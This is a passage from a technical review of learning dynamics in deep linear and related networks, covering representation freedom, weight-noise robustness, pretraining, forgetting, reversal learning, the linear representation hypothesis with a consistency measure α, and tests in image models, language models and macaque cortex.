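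Hidden representations can also differ greatly when their similarities are highly correlated. In the four-item task, the networks with λ = −10 and λ = 10 have exactly the same inner products between different items, so the correlation over those pairs is 1. Yet the representations of the canary and the salmon are nearly perpendicular in one network and have a cosine of 0.65 in the other.

The same freedom affects how one should interpret changes in representations over time. Recordings from several species and brain regions show that the activity associated with a stimulus can drift while perception and behaviour stay stable. In the random walk, a linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity soon performed badly, although the network's output never changed. Activity in a brain area could therefore drift while the overall function stays constant, if later stages adjust to match. This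 result shows that such drift is possible, but gives no evidence that brains drift for this reason. A network can also learn a new function by changing W2 alone, which leaves the hidden representation unchanged.

### Why noisy weights favour task-specific representations

Separately trained networks often end up with similar representations, which needs explaining if so many different ones would work. Braun and colleagues look for an advantage that only task-specific representations offer, and rule out two obvious candidates.

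Generalisation does not determine the hidden representation, because the error on new data depends only on the product W2W1. The best solution for a second data set therefore leaves the hidden layer as free as before. Robustness to noisy inputs does not determine the representation either. Independent input noise of variance σ² adds ½σ² times the squared size of W2W1 to the expected error, which favours least-squares solutions but does not determine how that product is split between the two layers.

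Noise in the weights is different. If Ξ1 and Ξ2 are random changes to the two layers, the output for an input x changes by

Ξ2W1x + W2Ξ1x + Ξ2Ξ1x.

On average, the squared size of the first term is proportional to that of the hidden activity W1x, and the squared size of the second is proportional to that of W2. The third is the same for every solution. Weight noise therefore causes more error when the hidden activity or output weights are large, and when the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error. In the two-item example, changing the cosine from 0.5 to −0.9 left the hidden activities at the same length but raised the squared size of W2 from 16 to 181, so the same noise in the first layer would add about eleven times as much squared error through the second term.

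In a λ-balanced network, the formulas above give W1 a squared size equal to the sum of √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 over the modes, and W2 the sum of √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2. (Dominé and colleagues swap these two expressions in their discussion of noise, which contradicts their definition of λ.) If the network has as many inputs as outputs and every weight has the same noise variance, the damage from weight noise is proportional to the total of the two squared sizes, apart from the constant term. For modes of strength √7, √3, 1 and 1, this total is 12.8 at λ = 0 and 42.3 at λ = 10 or −10. The balanced network is therefore the most robust to weight noise, and it doesn't matter which layer is too large. Input noise affects all three networks equally.

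Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards robust weights, or training methods that favour small weights, could explain why different networks and brains come to represent the same things in similar ways. They say only that some systems may have this bias, so one would need separate evidence of it before inferring a shared function from a shared representation. The mathematics supports the link between weight noise and task-specific similarity in two-layer linear networks, but whether weight noise has shaped representations in brains remains an empirical question.

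### Reshaping a trained ReLU network

Inserting an arbitrary G between the layers of a ReLU network would change its outputs, so Braun and colleagues used optimisation to look for alternative representations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST from small random weights, then altered it until the hidden activities for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every image in the training set. This is weaker than preserving the function, since the numerical outputs could change.

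They also applied changes that do preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training data. Such changes include multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, splitting a unit into two copies with half the outgoing weight each, adding units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones, and altering the weights from input directions that never occur in the training images. Even these restricted changes produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the digit classes.

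Across eight trained networks, the effects of noise resembled those in the linear theory. Input noise harmed only the networks whose weights from unused input directions had been altered. Weight noise harmed networks with rescaled, duplicated or added units more than the originals, although duplication hurt less because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. The comparison covers only these alterations to one kind of network, so it doesn't establish that the representation learned from small weights is the most robust one available to a ReLU network.

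## Starting from what an earlier task taught

Two networks with identical outputs can have different hidden representations, and the difference starts to matter when they learn a second task. The weights left by the first task are the starting weights for the second, so the formulas of the last two sections apply again. Below, Σxx and Σyx are sums over the examples.

### Pretraining on the inputs

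In the early years of deep learning, researchers often pretrained a network to reproduce its own inputs before training it on labels. Saxe and colleagues used their 2013 solution to work out when this helps. During pretraining Σyx equals Σxx, whose eigenvectors are the principal components of the inputs. Put them in the columns of a matrix Q. Starting from small weights, the first layer approaches

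W1 = R√M Qᵀ,

where R is orthogonal and M is a diagonal matrix that moves towards the identity. An aligned start for a later task with Σyx = USVᵀ needs a first layer of the form RD1Vᵀ, with D1 diagonal. Pretraining supplies one if Q = V, that is, if the principal components of the inputs match the input directions of the task.

Anyone can check this on a new data set by computing V from Σyx and testing whether VᵀΣxxV is close to diagonal. For example, suppose the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, and the task's input directions lie at 45° to those axes. VᵀΣxxV then has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, so the data fail the test.

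The condition is slightly less strict than it looks. If pretraining runs to the end, M is the identity and W1 is orthogonal, so W1 is an aligned first layer for any task. The match between Q and V still matters, because otherwise the unequal input variances mix the modes during the second stage.

Pretraining speeds up learning because the first layer no longer starts near zero. With white inputs, a mode of strength 1 whose two weights initially multiply to 0.001 is half learned at 3.45τ if the weights start equal. If pretraining has brought the input-side weight to 1 and the output-side weight starts at 0.001, it is half learned at 0.60τ.

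MNIST approximately meets the condition. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with five layers of neurons and 200 units in each hidden layer on the digits. They compared small random initial weights with greedy pretraining, in which each layer in turn learns to reconstruct the output of the layer below. The pretrained network finished training sooner, even counting the time spent on pretraining. This is probably because each pretraining stage trains only two weight matrices, so its plateau is much shorter than the full network's.

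In a linear network, pretraining only speeds up learning, since the network reaches the same minimum with or without it. Saxe and colleagues cite experiments in which pretraining also improved generalisation in nonlinear networks, but their analysis doesn't cover that effect.

### Forgetting

If a network moves on to a second task without further practice on the first, it may lose what it had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Braun and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on prior knowledge, calculate its size exactly. With whitened inputs, completing the square in the error on task i gives

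Ei = ½‖W2W1 − Σi‖² + ci,

where Σi is the task's input-output correlation matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The constant ci is the error that no linear map can remove. Once the network has learned task j, W2W1 equals Σj, so its error on task i is ½‖Σj − Σi‖² + ci.

Take the two-item task from the first section, in which A has the target (3, 1) and B the target (3, −1). An untrained network with zero output has an error of 10, and training removes all of it. Now suppose a second task changes B's target to (1, −1). The correlation matrices are

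| Task | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

The targets for tasks 1 and 2 differ by 2 in a single entry, so learning task 2 raises the error on task 1 from 0 to 2. If a third task then sets B's target to (2, −1), the error on task 1 falls to 0.5, even though the network has not been trained on task 1 again.

The order of the earlier tasks does not affect these numbers. If the weights are balanced and converge, the hidden similarities also depend only on the latest task, so neither the outputs nor the representation retains anything from the earlier ones. Dominé and colleagues show that later tasks can overwrite earlier knowledge at any λ.

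The final amount of forgetting doesn't depend on depth, since a single-matrix network would end at the same Σj. The exact solution also shows how forgetting unfolds, because it gives W2W1, and therefore the error on every old task, at each moment of training on the new one. The formula requires the new task to cover every input direction. If task 2 contained only item B, a single-matrix network would keep its output for A, but a two-layer network's output for A would change because both items share its output weights.

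Braun and colleagues trained 50 linear, tanh and ReLU networks on one task and then a second, and compared how much the networks forgot of the first task with the predicted amount. The prediction held for the linear networks. The nonlinear networks typically forgot more, and values calculated before training did not predict how much. Their weights also quickly became unbalanced. Linear and nonlinear networks differed in the same way over a sequence of five tasks. The linear formula described a tanh network fairly well when training started from small weights. The prediction may fail for nonlinear networks on a second task because training then starts from larger weights.

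### Reversing a mode

Networks learn some new tasks much more slowly than the distance between the old and new correlation matrices would suggest. The clearest case is reversal, in which an input pattern keeps its strength but requires the opposite output. A network with just one input weight a and one output weight b shows the problem.

Suppose the network has learned a mode of strength −1 with balanced weights, a = 1 and b = −1, and the target changes to +1. At first, a falls at the rate 2/τ and b rises at the same rate. The weights stay equal in size and opposite in sign, so they move toward the saddle at zero, and the output never becomes positive.

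In a simulation, rounding errors eventually push the weights off this path. Braun and colleagues found that their simulated networks learned the reversed task after a long delay near the saddle. A single-matrix network has no saddle, and it learns the reversed task without this delay.

Imbalance between the layers removes the obstacle. With λ = b² − a², the product u = ab follows the earlier equation for unequal layers,

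τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)·(1 − u).

At u = 0 the right-hand side equals |λ|, so the imbalance sets how fast the product passes through zero. For small positive λ, going from u = −1 to u = 0.5 takes about τ·ln(2.83/λ), which is 5.6τ for λ = 0.01 and 14.9τ for λ = 10⁻⁶. A single matrix takes 1.4τ, and the two-layer network with λ = 1 takes only about 1.1τ.

A network starting from new balanced weights with a product of 0.001 takes 3.45τ to learn the mode to the same point. So if λ is below about 0.09, discarding the old weights is quicker than reversing them. λ is conserved and keeps the value it had before the first task, so a network that began with tiny weights and learned its first task in clear stages also reverses slowly.

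The sign of λ doesn't affect these times, but it determines which weight changes sign. If the first layer is larger, a never falls below √|λ| and only b crosses zero, so the hidden layer keeps responding to the input pattern throughout the reversal. If the second layer is larger, a crosses zero, so the hidden response disappears and then returns with the opposite sign.

Dominé and colleagues proved that reversal succeeds whenever λ is not zero. They also counted the training steps networks needed for a reversal and for a randomly chosen new task over a range of λ. Training slowed catastrophically only for the reversal at λ = 0.

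### Revising a hierarchy

A small correction to structured knowledge can reverse one of the modes a network has learned. In the task with four living things, if the network then has to learn that the canary swims and the salmon flies, the first two modes stay the same. The third mode, which separates the two animals, keeps its input direction and its strength of 1, but its output direction changes sign.

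The swap raises the error from 0 to 2. The error then falls to 0.5 and stays there for a while, as the third mode approaches zero. At this stage the network's output is ½ for both "fly" and "swim", whichever animal it receives. It no longer distinguishes the canary from the salmon but still treats both as animals.

Braun and colleagues tested such revisions on the hierarchy of eight living things from the section on unaligned weights. Swapping two neighbouring nodes at any level of the tree, such as the two fish, is equivalent to reversal learning. After such a swap, their exact solution stopped at a saddle point, and the simulation escaped it only after a long delay. The determinant argument from that section applies to any two items, not only neighbours. Exchanging them multiplies the determinant of Σyx by −1, so exactly balanced gradient flow can't complete the revision when there are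 as many features as items.

In a second test, the same eight items received new features that formed a colour hierarchy, with cold and warm colours at the top and primary and non-primary ones below. The tree had nearly the same shape as the old one, but the network learned it no faster than it would have from random balanced weights of similar size. The solution would lead us to expect this, because a linear network stores particular input and output directions, and its weights don't represent the tree's shape separately from the features.

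Learned weights are already large, so they can avoid the initial plateau of a network with tiny weights. Comparing them with other weights of similar size shows whether their content also helps. Braun and colleagues found that it gives no further advantage on the colour task, but this doesn't rule out an advantage on tasks that reuse the old input directions.

### Transferring a new property

Adding one property to a familiar item does reuse the representations learned earlier. Dominé and colleagues trained networks with λ between −10 and 10 on a hierarchy. Then, as in the section on hierarchies, they added an output unit for a new feature, "eats worms", and trained only its incoming weights on the goldfish.

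In the four-item task, if the canary gains the new property, the outputs for the other items equal the cosines given in the previous section. The last two columns give the total squared error on the three untrained items under different assumptions about which items really have the property.

| λ | Output for the salmon | Output for the oak or rose | Error if both animals have it | Error if only the canary has it |
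|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Dominé and colleagues likewise found that networks with larger λ transferred the feature better along the hierarchy. The new output unit depends only on the first layer, whose similarities reflect the task more strongly as λ increases.

They measure success by assuming that close relatives of the goldfish are likely to share the feature. The ranking reverses for a property that belongs to only one item, as the last column of the table shows. A large λ therefore makes a network extend new facts more widely, which helps only if the facts follow the old categories.

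### Rebalancing before fine-tuning

Training preserves λ, but Dominé and colleagues change it by hand between two tasks. They rescale each mode's weights in the two layers while keeping the trained network's singular vectors and outputs the same. At λ = 0, a mode of strength 1 has a weight of 1 in each layer. Rebalancing it to λ = 10 changes the weights to 0.31 in the first layer and 3.18 in the second, with the same product.

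They trained the rebalanced networks on three new tasks. The first gave an item a feature that another item already had, the second reversed a mode, and the third doubled the strength of every mode. In all three, the loss on the new task was highest, and learning slowest, when the new λ was close to zero. Networks that kept their original λ performed much like those rebalanced to the same value, as expected from the conservation law.

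The third task is easy to check by hand. A mode that has to grow from 1 to 2 covers 90% of the distance in 0.74τ at λ = 0 and in 0.22τ at λ = 10. Both networks eventually compute the same function. Dominé and colleagues describe the lower loss as better fine-tuning performance, but with data that determine the whole linear map, rebalancing can change only the speed of learning and the final hidden representation. (Exact reversal at λ = 0 is the exception, since gradient flow then never reaches the solution.)

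Dominé and colleagues also point out a possible link to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large language models. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to it, one starting at random values and the other at zero. This product is a two-layer linear network, and when the matrices are narrow enough, its starting weights are approximately λ-balanced. The variance of the random matrix determines the size of λ. They leave the consequences for LoRA to later work.

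### How pretraining affects generalisation

When the second task has little data, many functions fit it, and pretraining can influence which one the network finds. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives this influence for diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own path to a single output. Each input's coefficient β is the difference between two products of two weights, so that it can start at zero.

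Their networks learn one task, keep the first-layer weights, reset the output weights to a value γ, and then learn a second task. Among all functions that fit the new data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty on its coefficients. An input's penalty depends on a number k, given by

√k = 2c(1 + m)·(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².

Here β is the coefficient from pretraining and c is the overall size of the original weights. The number m compares the original layers and runs from −1, when only the output layer is nonzero, to 1, when only the first layer is. (Anguita and colleagues call it λ, but its sign is opposite to that of λ here.)

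A large β raises k, which lowers the penalty for using the input again. The penalty grows with the square of the new coefficient when k is large, which favours spreading the solution over many inputs, as in lazy learning. When k is small, it grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favours using only a few inputs, as in rich learning.

For example, let c = 0.01 and γ = 0, and compare an input that had a coefficient of 1 in pretraining with one that had none. If the two layers started equal (m = 0), the penalty on a new coefficient of 1 is 7.8 times as large for the unused input as for the used one. Splitting the coefficient between two used inputs reduces the penalty by 48%, so training tends to spread it across old features rather than select among them. If the first layer started much smaller (m = −0.99), the penalty is only 1.9 times as large for the unused input, and splitting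 reduces it by 16%. Training still favors old features but now tends to select a few of them.

Anguita and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between dependence on pretraining and feature learning during fine-tuning. At the extremes, the network is rich but independent of pretraining, lazy but dependent on it, or lazy and independent of it. Small starting weights in the first layer can produce an intermediate regime that is both rich and dependent on pretraining. This regime generalises best when the new task needs only a subset of the old features. Other starting weights work better for tasks that need other mixtures of old and new features.

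The relative size of the layers does not change the function these networks learn in pretraining, only the hidden weights, and through them the second task. The formula for the penalty follows from gradient flow, but the predicted generalisation error relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Most of the analysis also assumes enough pretraining data to recover the first task exactly. In experiments with image classifiers (ResNets) and with transformers that learned modular arithmetic, Anguita and colleagues found that the same properties of the starting weights affected generalisation after fine-tuning.

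### Individual differences in animals

Dominé and colleagues suggest that different values of λ might explain why animals learn reversals differently, but they don't test this on behavioural data. The closest evidence is about how an animal's early behaviour shapes its later learning of a single task. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel based on whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty mice reached an accuracy of at least 70%, after a median of 19 days.

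Before the mice used the pattern, many developed a preference for one side, and this preference predicted their strategy weeks later. These mice became more sensitive to patterns on the side they had preferred. Some mice learned to use patterns on only one side and chose the other side whenever they saw nothing on the first. Mice that did this were about as accurate as those that used both sides, just as linear networks can perform similarly with different solutions.

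Liebana and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward, in a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. Dopamine responses to a pattern grew only if the mouse had associated that pattern with a choice, even when its accuracy was equally high for both sides. Mice that ignored one side failed to learn about it despite strong dopamine responses to reward. Liebana and colleagues suggest that these mice may have lacked a trainable representation of the ignored pattern. Similarly, in the two-layer equations, an output weight can't grow if the hidden layer doesn't respond to the input.

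A deep network trained by reinforcement learning reproduced the mice's varied but predictable trajectories, and Liebana and colleagues traced its stage-like transitions to a hierarchy of saddle points. Standard models with fixed representations could not explain the results. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, 2024) links differences between individuals to neural responses present before learning.

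This evidence supports the general claim that the starting state shapes the path of learning, and it is consistent with the role of saddles in deep networks. It doesn't test the formulas for forgetting or reversal, because Liebana and colleagues kept the task the same from the first day. A direct test would be to reverse a learned association and check for the long pause near zero output that the theory predicts for nearly balanced layers.

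## When concepts become consistent directions in the hidden layer

A network can apply what it has learned about one group of items to another only if its hidden layer represents the relevant difference in the same way for both. For example, the hidden direction that separates red squares from red circles should also separate blue squares from blue circles. In the July 2026 preprint *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham solve for how this consistency develops during training in a linear network.

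### Concepts as directions

Researchers who study language models often assume that a model represents a concept, such as gender or the truth of a statement, as a direction in its hidden activity. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. It implies, for instance, that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Linear probes and steering both rely on this hypothesis. A linear probe reads a concept by measuring how far the hidden activity extends along one direction, and steering adds such a direction to the activity to change the model's behavior.

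*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, collects evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true from false statements across many topics. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) cites known exceptions, which are features that need more than one dimension. It also describes the idea that models fit many features into a limited space by using nearly perpendicular directions, which makes the features interfere with one another.

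### Measuring consistency

Yang and colleagues consider four classes of item: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The shape direction for the red items is the average hidden activity for red squares minus the average for red circles, and the shape direction for the blue items is defined the same way. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is α, which they call abstraction, a term from neuroscience. If α is 1, the two directions are the same. If it is 0, they are perpendicular, and if it is negative, they are partly opposite. Yang and colleagues show that α = 1 is equivalent to the exact condition in formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis, where changing a concept moves the representation in the same direction whatever the other concepts are.

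The value of α largely controls whether a probe works in a new context. Suppose a probe separates squares from circles along the red shape direction, and we move its threshold to the midpoint between the two blue classes. Let d be the distance between the averages of the blue classes, and σ the standard deviation of the blue items along the probe's direction. If the probe's scores are roughly normal, its error rate on blue items is

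Φ(−dα/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 4σ, the error is 2% at α = 1, 9% at 0.67, 25% at 0.33 and 50% at 0. In a small ReLU network that Yang and colleagues trained on artificial data, this formula closely matched the error of a transferred probe over the course of training. But a rise in α doesn't guarantee a better probe, because training also changes d and σ.

Values of α below 1 depend on the coordinates of the hidden space. An invertible linear map keeps parallel directions parallel, but it can change the angle between any other two directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a map leaves a language model's output probabilities unchanged if the vectors for the output words change to match. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine α when it is below 1, just as it didn't determine the hidden similarities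 in earlier sections. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### A model with two concepts

Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any vector that depends only on these two labels has the form

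m + s·p + c·q + sc·r.

Here m is the overall average, p is the effect of shape, q is the effect of colour, and r is an interaction between them. The shape direction is 2(p + r) among red items and 2(p − r) among blue ones. If p and r are perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖r‖²/‖p‖².

Yang and colleagues call the shape mode the signal and the interaction mode noise. This noise is systematic rather than random, because the interaction mode separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. The same formula applies to the inputs, with ratio νx, and to the targets, with ratio νy.

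Two assumptions make the model solvable. The first is that the similarity of two different items depends only on whether they share a shape and whether they share a colour. This symmetry requires classes to be equally common and rules out data in which, say, most red items are squares. Under this symmetry, the inputs, targets and hidden layer have the same modes throughout training, and each mode evolves independently, as it does from an aligned start. If the inputs satisfy the symmetry, a wide hidden layer with small or large random weights approximately satisfies it too, because its hidden similarities are nearly proportional to those of the inputs. Its initial α is therefore close to that of the inputs.

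The other assumption is that the output weights W2 are always at their optimum for the current hidden layer, as if they learned infinitely fast. The loss includes a penalty of ‖W2‖²/2γ on these weights but no penalty on W1. Let x, y and h be the strengths of one mode in the inputs, targets and hidden layer, now measured as squared sizes summed over the items. With the best output weights, the mode contributes

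½·y/(1 + γh)

to the loss, so only the first layer is left to train. Since h equals x times the square of a first-layer weight, gradient flow gives

τ dh/dt = 2γxy·h/(1 + γh)².

While h is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy/τ. Once γh is large, growth slows, and h approaches 2√(xyt/γτ). The exact solution covers both phases: the quantity

½(γh)² + 2γh + ln(γh)

increases at the constant rate 2γxy/τ. This determines h at any time, and α follows from the strengths of the signal and interaction modes.

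### The value at the end of training

At late times, every hidden strength is proportional to √(xy), so the ratio of interaction to signal approaches √(νxνy). The final consistency is therefore

α = (1 − √(νxνy))/(1 + √(νxνy)).

For example, if νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.08, the inputs have α = 0.33 and the targets have α = 0.85. The product of the two ratios is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, so the hidden layer ends at α = 0.67. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the hidden layer ends at α = 1.

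The balanced two-layer networks of earlier sections reach the same value without an infinitely fast output layer. Once such a network has learned a mode, the mode has strength x at the input and y at the output. Both layers multiply this strength by the same factor, so it is √(xy) in the hidden layer.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the data alone determine the final α. This holds in their model because nothing limits the first layer, which keeps growing until its starting weights no longer matter. In an ordinary two-layer network, which stops changing when it fits the data, the relative size of the layers also matters. Suppose the inputs are white (νx = 1) and, in the input-output correlation, the signal has strength 1 and the interaction has strength 0.2. The formula for λ-balanced weights gives a final α of 0.67 at λ = 0, 0.92 at λ = 10 and 0.005 at λ = −10. A network with a large first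 layer can therefore learn the task perfectly and still have almost no consistent shape direction.

### Why consistency can peak during training

In the example, the product xy is 25 times as large for the signal as for the interaction. The signal therefore grows 25 times as fast at first, but its final strength is only 5 times as large. The interaction falls far behind and later partly catches up, so α rises above its final value and then falls back. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever νxνy is between 0 and 1 and α starts below its final value.

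The height of the peak depends on the size of the starting weights. The table follows the example with γ and both signal strengths, x and y, set to 1. In every row, α starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.67.

| Starting strength of the signal in the hidden layer | Highest α | Time of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 3,800τ |
| 1 | 0.79 | 33τ |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 12τ |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 12τ |

Small starting weights, which lead to rich learning, bring the network close to perfect consistency, while with large ones α barely exceeds its final value. From a starting strength of 0.001, α stays above 0.9 from 1.2τ to 130τ, and from 10⁻⁶ it stays there until about 237τ. This period grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting strength, so someone who stops training during it could easily mistake the high α for its final value.

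Assuming a fast output layer changes the early path of learning. Yang and colleagues compared their model with ordinary training, in which both layers had the same learning rate and the output weights started at zero. The two differed early on, when α peaked in the model with optimal output weights, but became close later. They regard the assumption as useful for the later stages but not the earliest one.

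α can also peak without this assumption, because a balanced two-layer network learns strong modes first, which has a similar effect. With the same inputs and targets, and each mode starting at 0.001, the S-shaped learning curves give α = 0.99 at 5τ, when the network has learned the signal but hardly any of the interaction. By 15τ, α has fallen to 0.82, and it continues to fall toward 0.67.

### More layers

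In a balanced network with L weight matrices, each matrix multiplies a mode's strength by the same factor. After l matrices, the ratio of interaction to signal at the end of training is therefore

νx^(1 − l/L) · νy^(l/L).

Yang and colleagues prove the same law for their own model when the hidden layers are balanced. In the example, a network with four matrices has α = 0.52, 0.67 and 0.78 in its three hidden layers. With ten matrices, α reaches 0.82 in the last hidden layer, and it approaches the targets' value of 0.85 as more matrices are added.

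Depth thus makes concepts more consistent if the targets are more consistent than the inputs, and less consistent if the reverse is true. Hand-made labels usually have little interaction, but νy may be considerably larger in next-word prediction, where each target is a single word sampled from many possible ones.

### What nonlinear units change

Yang and colleagues extend the theory to two-layer networks with infinitely many hidden units, assuming Gaussian inputs. They calculate α before and after the nonlinear function.

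For erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, the final α before the nonlinearity approaches the linear law if the function is nearly linear over its inputs and the penalty on the output weights is weak enough. When the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends at α = 1, but a ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. At νx = 2, the formula gives α = 0.47. As the interaction comes to dominate the inputs completely, α approaches −1, so the shape direction among blue items becomes the opposite of the one among red items. These results assume that shape and colour are equally strong and that the targets and starting representation have zero mean. They fit earlier experiments in which tanh networks often developed more consistent directions than ReLU networks.

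Leaky ReLU units are less extreme. With νx = 0.6, νy = 0.1 and a slope of 0.5 for negative values, the predicted final α is 0.65, compared with 0.61 in a linear network.

Both kinds of nonlinearity make concept directions less consistent as soon as they act. If a hidden unit receives s + c, its input is 2 for red squares, 0 for blue squares and red circles, and −2 for blue circles, so squares and circles differ by 2 in either colour. A ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, so the difference stays 2 among red items but falls to 0 among blue ones.

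Yang and colleagues prove that, for erf and leaky ReLU units, α after the nonlinearity equals α before it times a factor between 0 and 1. According to the formulas for ReLU, α falls from 1 to 0.47 and from 0.67 to 0.35 when shape and colour are equally strong, the inputs to the units have zero mean, and all items in a class are identical.

### Why earlier proofs found perfect consistency

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of next-word prediction in which hidden concepts generate both the contexts and the words that follow. In a language model, the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities is a linear function of the context's vector. Jiang and colleagues show that matching these log-ratios leads to linear structure, which they attribute to how a model learns probabilities rather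 than to its architecture. Yang and colleagues restate the result in terms of α, which gradient descent brings to 1 in the limit of infinite training. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that networks have perfectly consistent concepts in their last layer at the global minimum of the loss.

The main difference is in the targets. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, νy is 0, and the linear law also gives α = 1. Targets with an interaction lower the final value of α unless the inputs have no interaction. The earlier proofs also describe only the end of training, which may take a long time to reach. In the two-concept model with νx = 0.5 and νy = 0, α reaches 0.95 after 1.5τ from a starting strength of 0.001, but only after about 9,700τ from a starting strength of 10. An imperfect α in a trained network could therefore come from interaction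 in the data, from a nonlinearity or from stopping too early, and we can't tell which from its value alone.

### Tests in image and language models

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions on 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-generated images. They selected images of red and blue cubes and spheres, in which the background colours, size and orientation varied at random. They then trained small residual networks to produce targets with a chosen νy, and averaged each result over 20 random initialisations.

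With νy = 0.01 and 1,000 images per class, the highest α in the last layer fell as the variance of the starting weights rose from 0.03 to 30. With νy = 0.25 and 100 images per class, the final α rose as the number of residual blocks increased from two to eight. In the eight-block networks, it also rose from layer to layer. Although these networks are nonlinear and convolutional and were trained with a different optimiser, all three trends agree with the linear theory, but only in direction. The first test doesn't check whether the final α is independent of the starting weights.

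They then used the result about nonlinear units to try to improve probes in large pretrained models. In one transformer block at a time, they replaced GELU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part, with the identity, reran the model and measured α in the block's output. The proof doesn't cover GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

The shape direction was measured in DINOv3, an image model with 24 blocks, using 4,000 images from 3D Shapes. The change to the model raised α or left it about the same in every block. In the unmodified model, α also increased through the layers, as the depth law predicts when targets are more consistent than inputs.

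For Gemma 4 E2B, a language model with 35 blocks, the concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Here α was the average cosine between the difference vectors of every two word pairs. When they altered the last block, α rose for every concept, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. For each concept, they also trained a probe on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested it on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

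The rise in α across all 18 concepts is good evidence that this nonlinearity makes the directions less consistent. The probes improve only slightly, by an average of less than one word per concept on test sets of 80 words. They were already accurate even though α was only about 0.2, probably because training on many pairs averages out the differences specific to each word. This α compares individual word pairs rather than class averages, so its value isn't comparable with those in the two-concept model.

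### Recordings from macaque visual cortex

If the brain's visual areas resemble the layers of a deep network, concept directions should be more consistent in later areas. Yang and colleagues tested this with public recordings from two macaques, comparing area V4 with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later visual area. They chose images of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs. The limb direction, for example, is the response to tables minus the response to boats among artificial things, and the response to animals minus the response to fruits among natural ones.

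To make the comparison fair, they used 88 recording sites from each area and repeated the analysis 500 times with resampled images, objects and IT sites. The value of α was higher in IT by 0.676 for limbs and by 0.682 for naturalness, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Probes that learned a concept in one context also transferred better in IT:

| Concept | Transfer accuracy in V4 | Transfer accuracy in IT |
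|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 37% | 60% |
| Naturalness | 39% | 66% |

Chance is 50%, so in V4 a direction from one context tended to point the wrong way in the other. The difference between the areas is large, but it comes from one set of four categories with eight objects each, and one of the animals contributed only 18 of the V4 sites. The difference also agrees with earlier findings that IT separates different properties of an image better than V4 does. The recordings support the predicted order of the two areas but don't show how α changed as the animals learned, so they can't distinguish this theory from others that predict more consistent concepts in later areas.

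## Gated linear networks and ReLU networks

Some tasks require different responses to the same numbers in different contexts. For example, a network might receive two random numbers and a context signal that determines which one to report. A linear network that applies the same weights in both contexts can do no better than report their average. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) solves such tasks with gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch pathways on or off for each input. With one pathway per context, each pathway learns to pass on the number required in its context. The whole network computes a nonlinear function, but each pathway is linear, so most of the earlier theory still applies. Below, correlation matrices are averages over the examples.

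A ReLU unit also has a gate. Its activity is w·x times a factor that equals 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. But this gate depends on the unit's own weights, so it can change during training, whereas Saxe and colleagues treat the gates in a gated linear network as part of the data set.

### The reduced equations

Let p be a pathway from input to output, Wp the product of its weight matrices, and gp its gate for a given example. The network's output is the sum of gpWpx over all pathways. A small change to one weight matrix therefore affects the output only on examples for which a pathway through that matrix is on. Repeating the gradient calculation from the first section gives two kinds of correlation matrix:

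Σyx(p) = average of gp·y xᵀ

Σxx(j, p) = average of gj·gp·x xᵀ.

A weight matrix We then changes according to

τ dWe/dt = sum over pathways p through We of (weights after We)ᵀ [Σyx(p) − sum over j of WjΣxx(j, p)] (weights before We)ᵀ.
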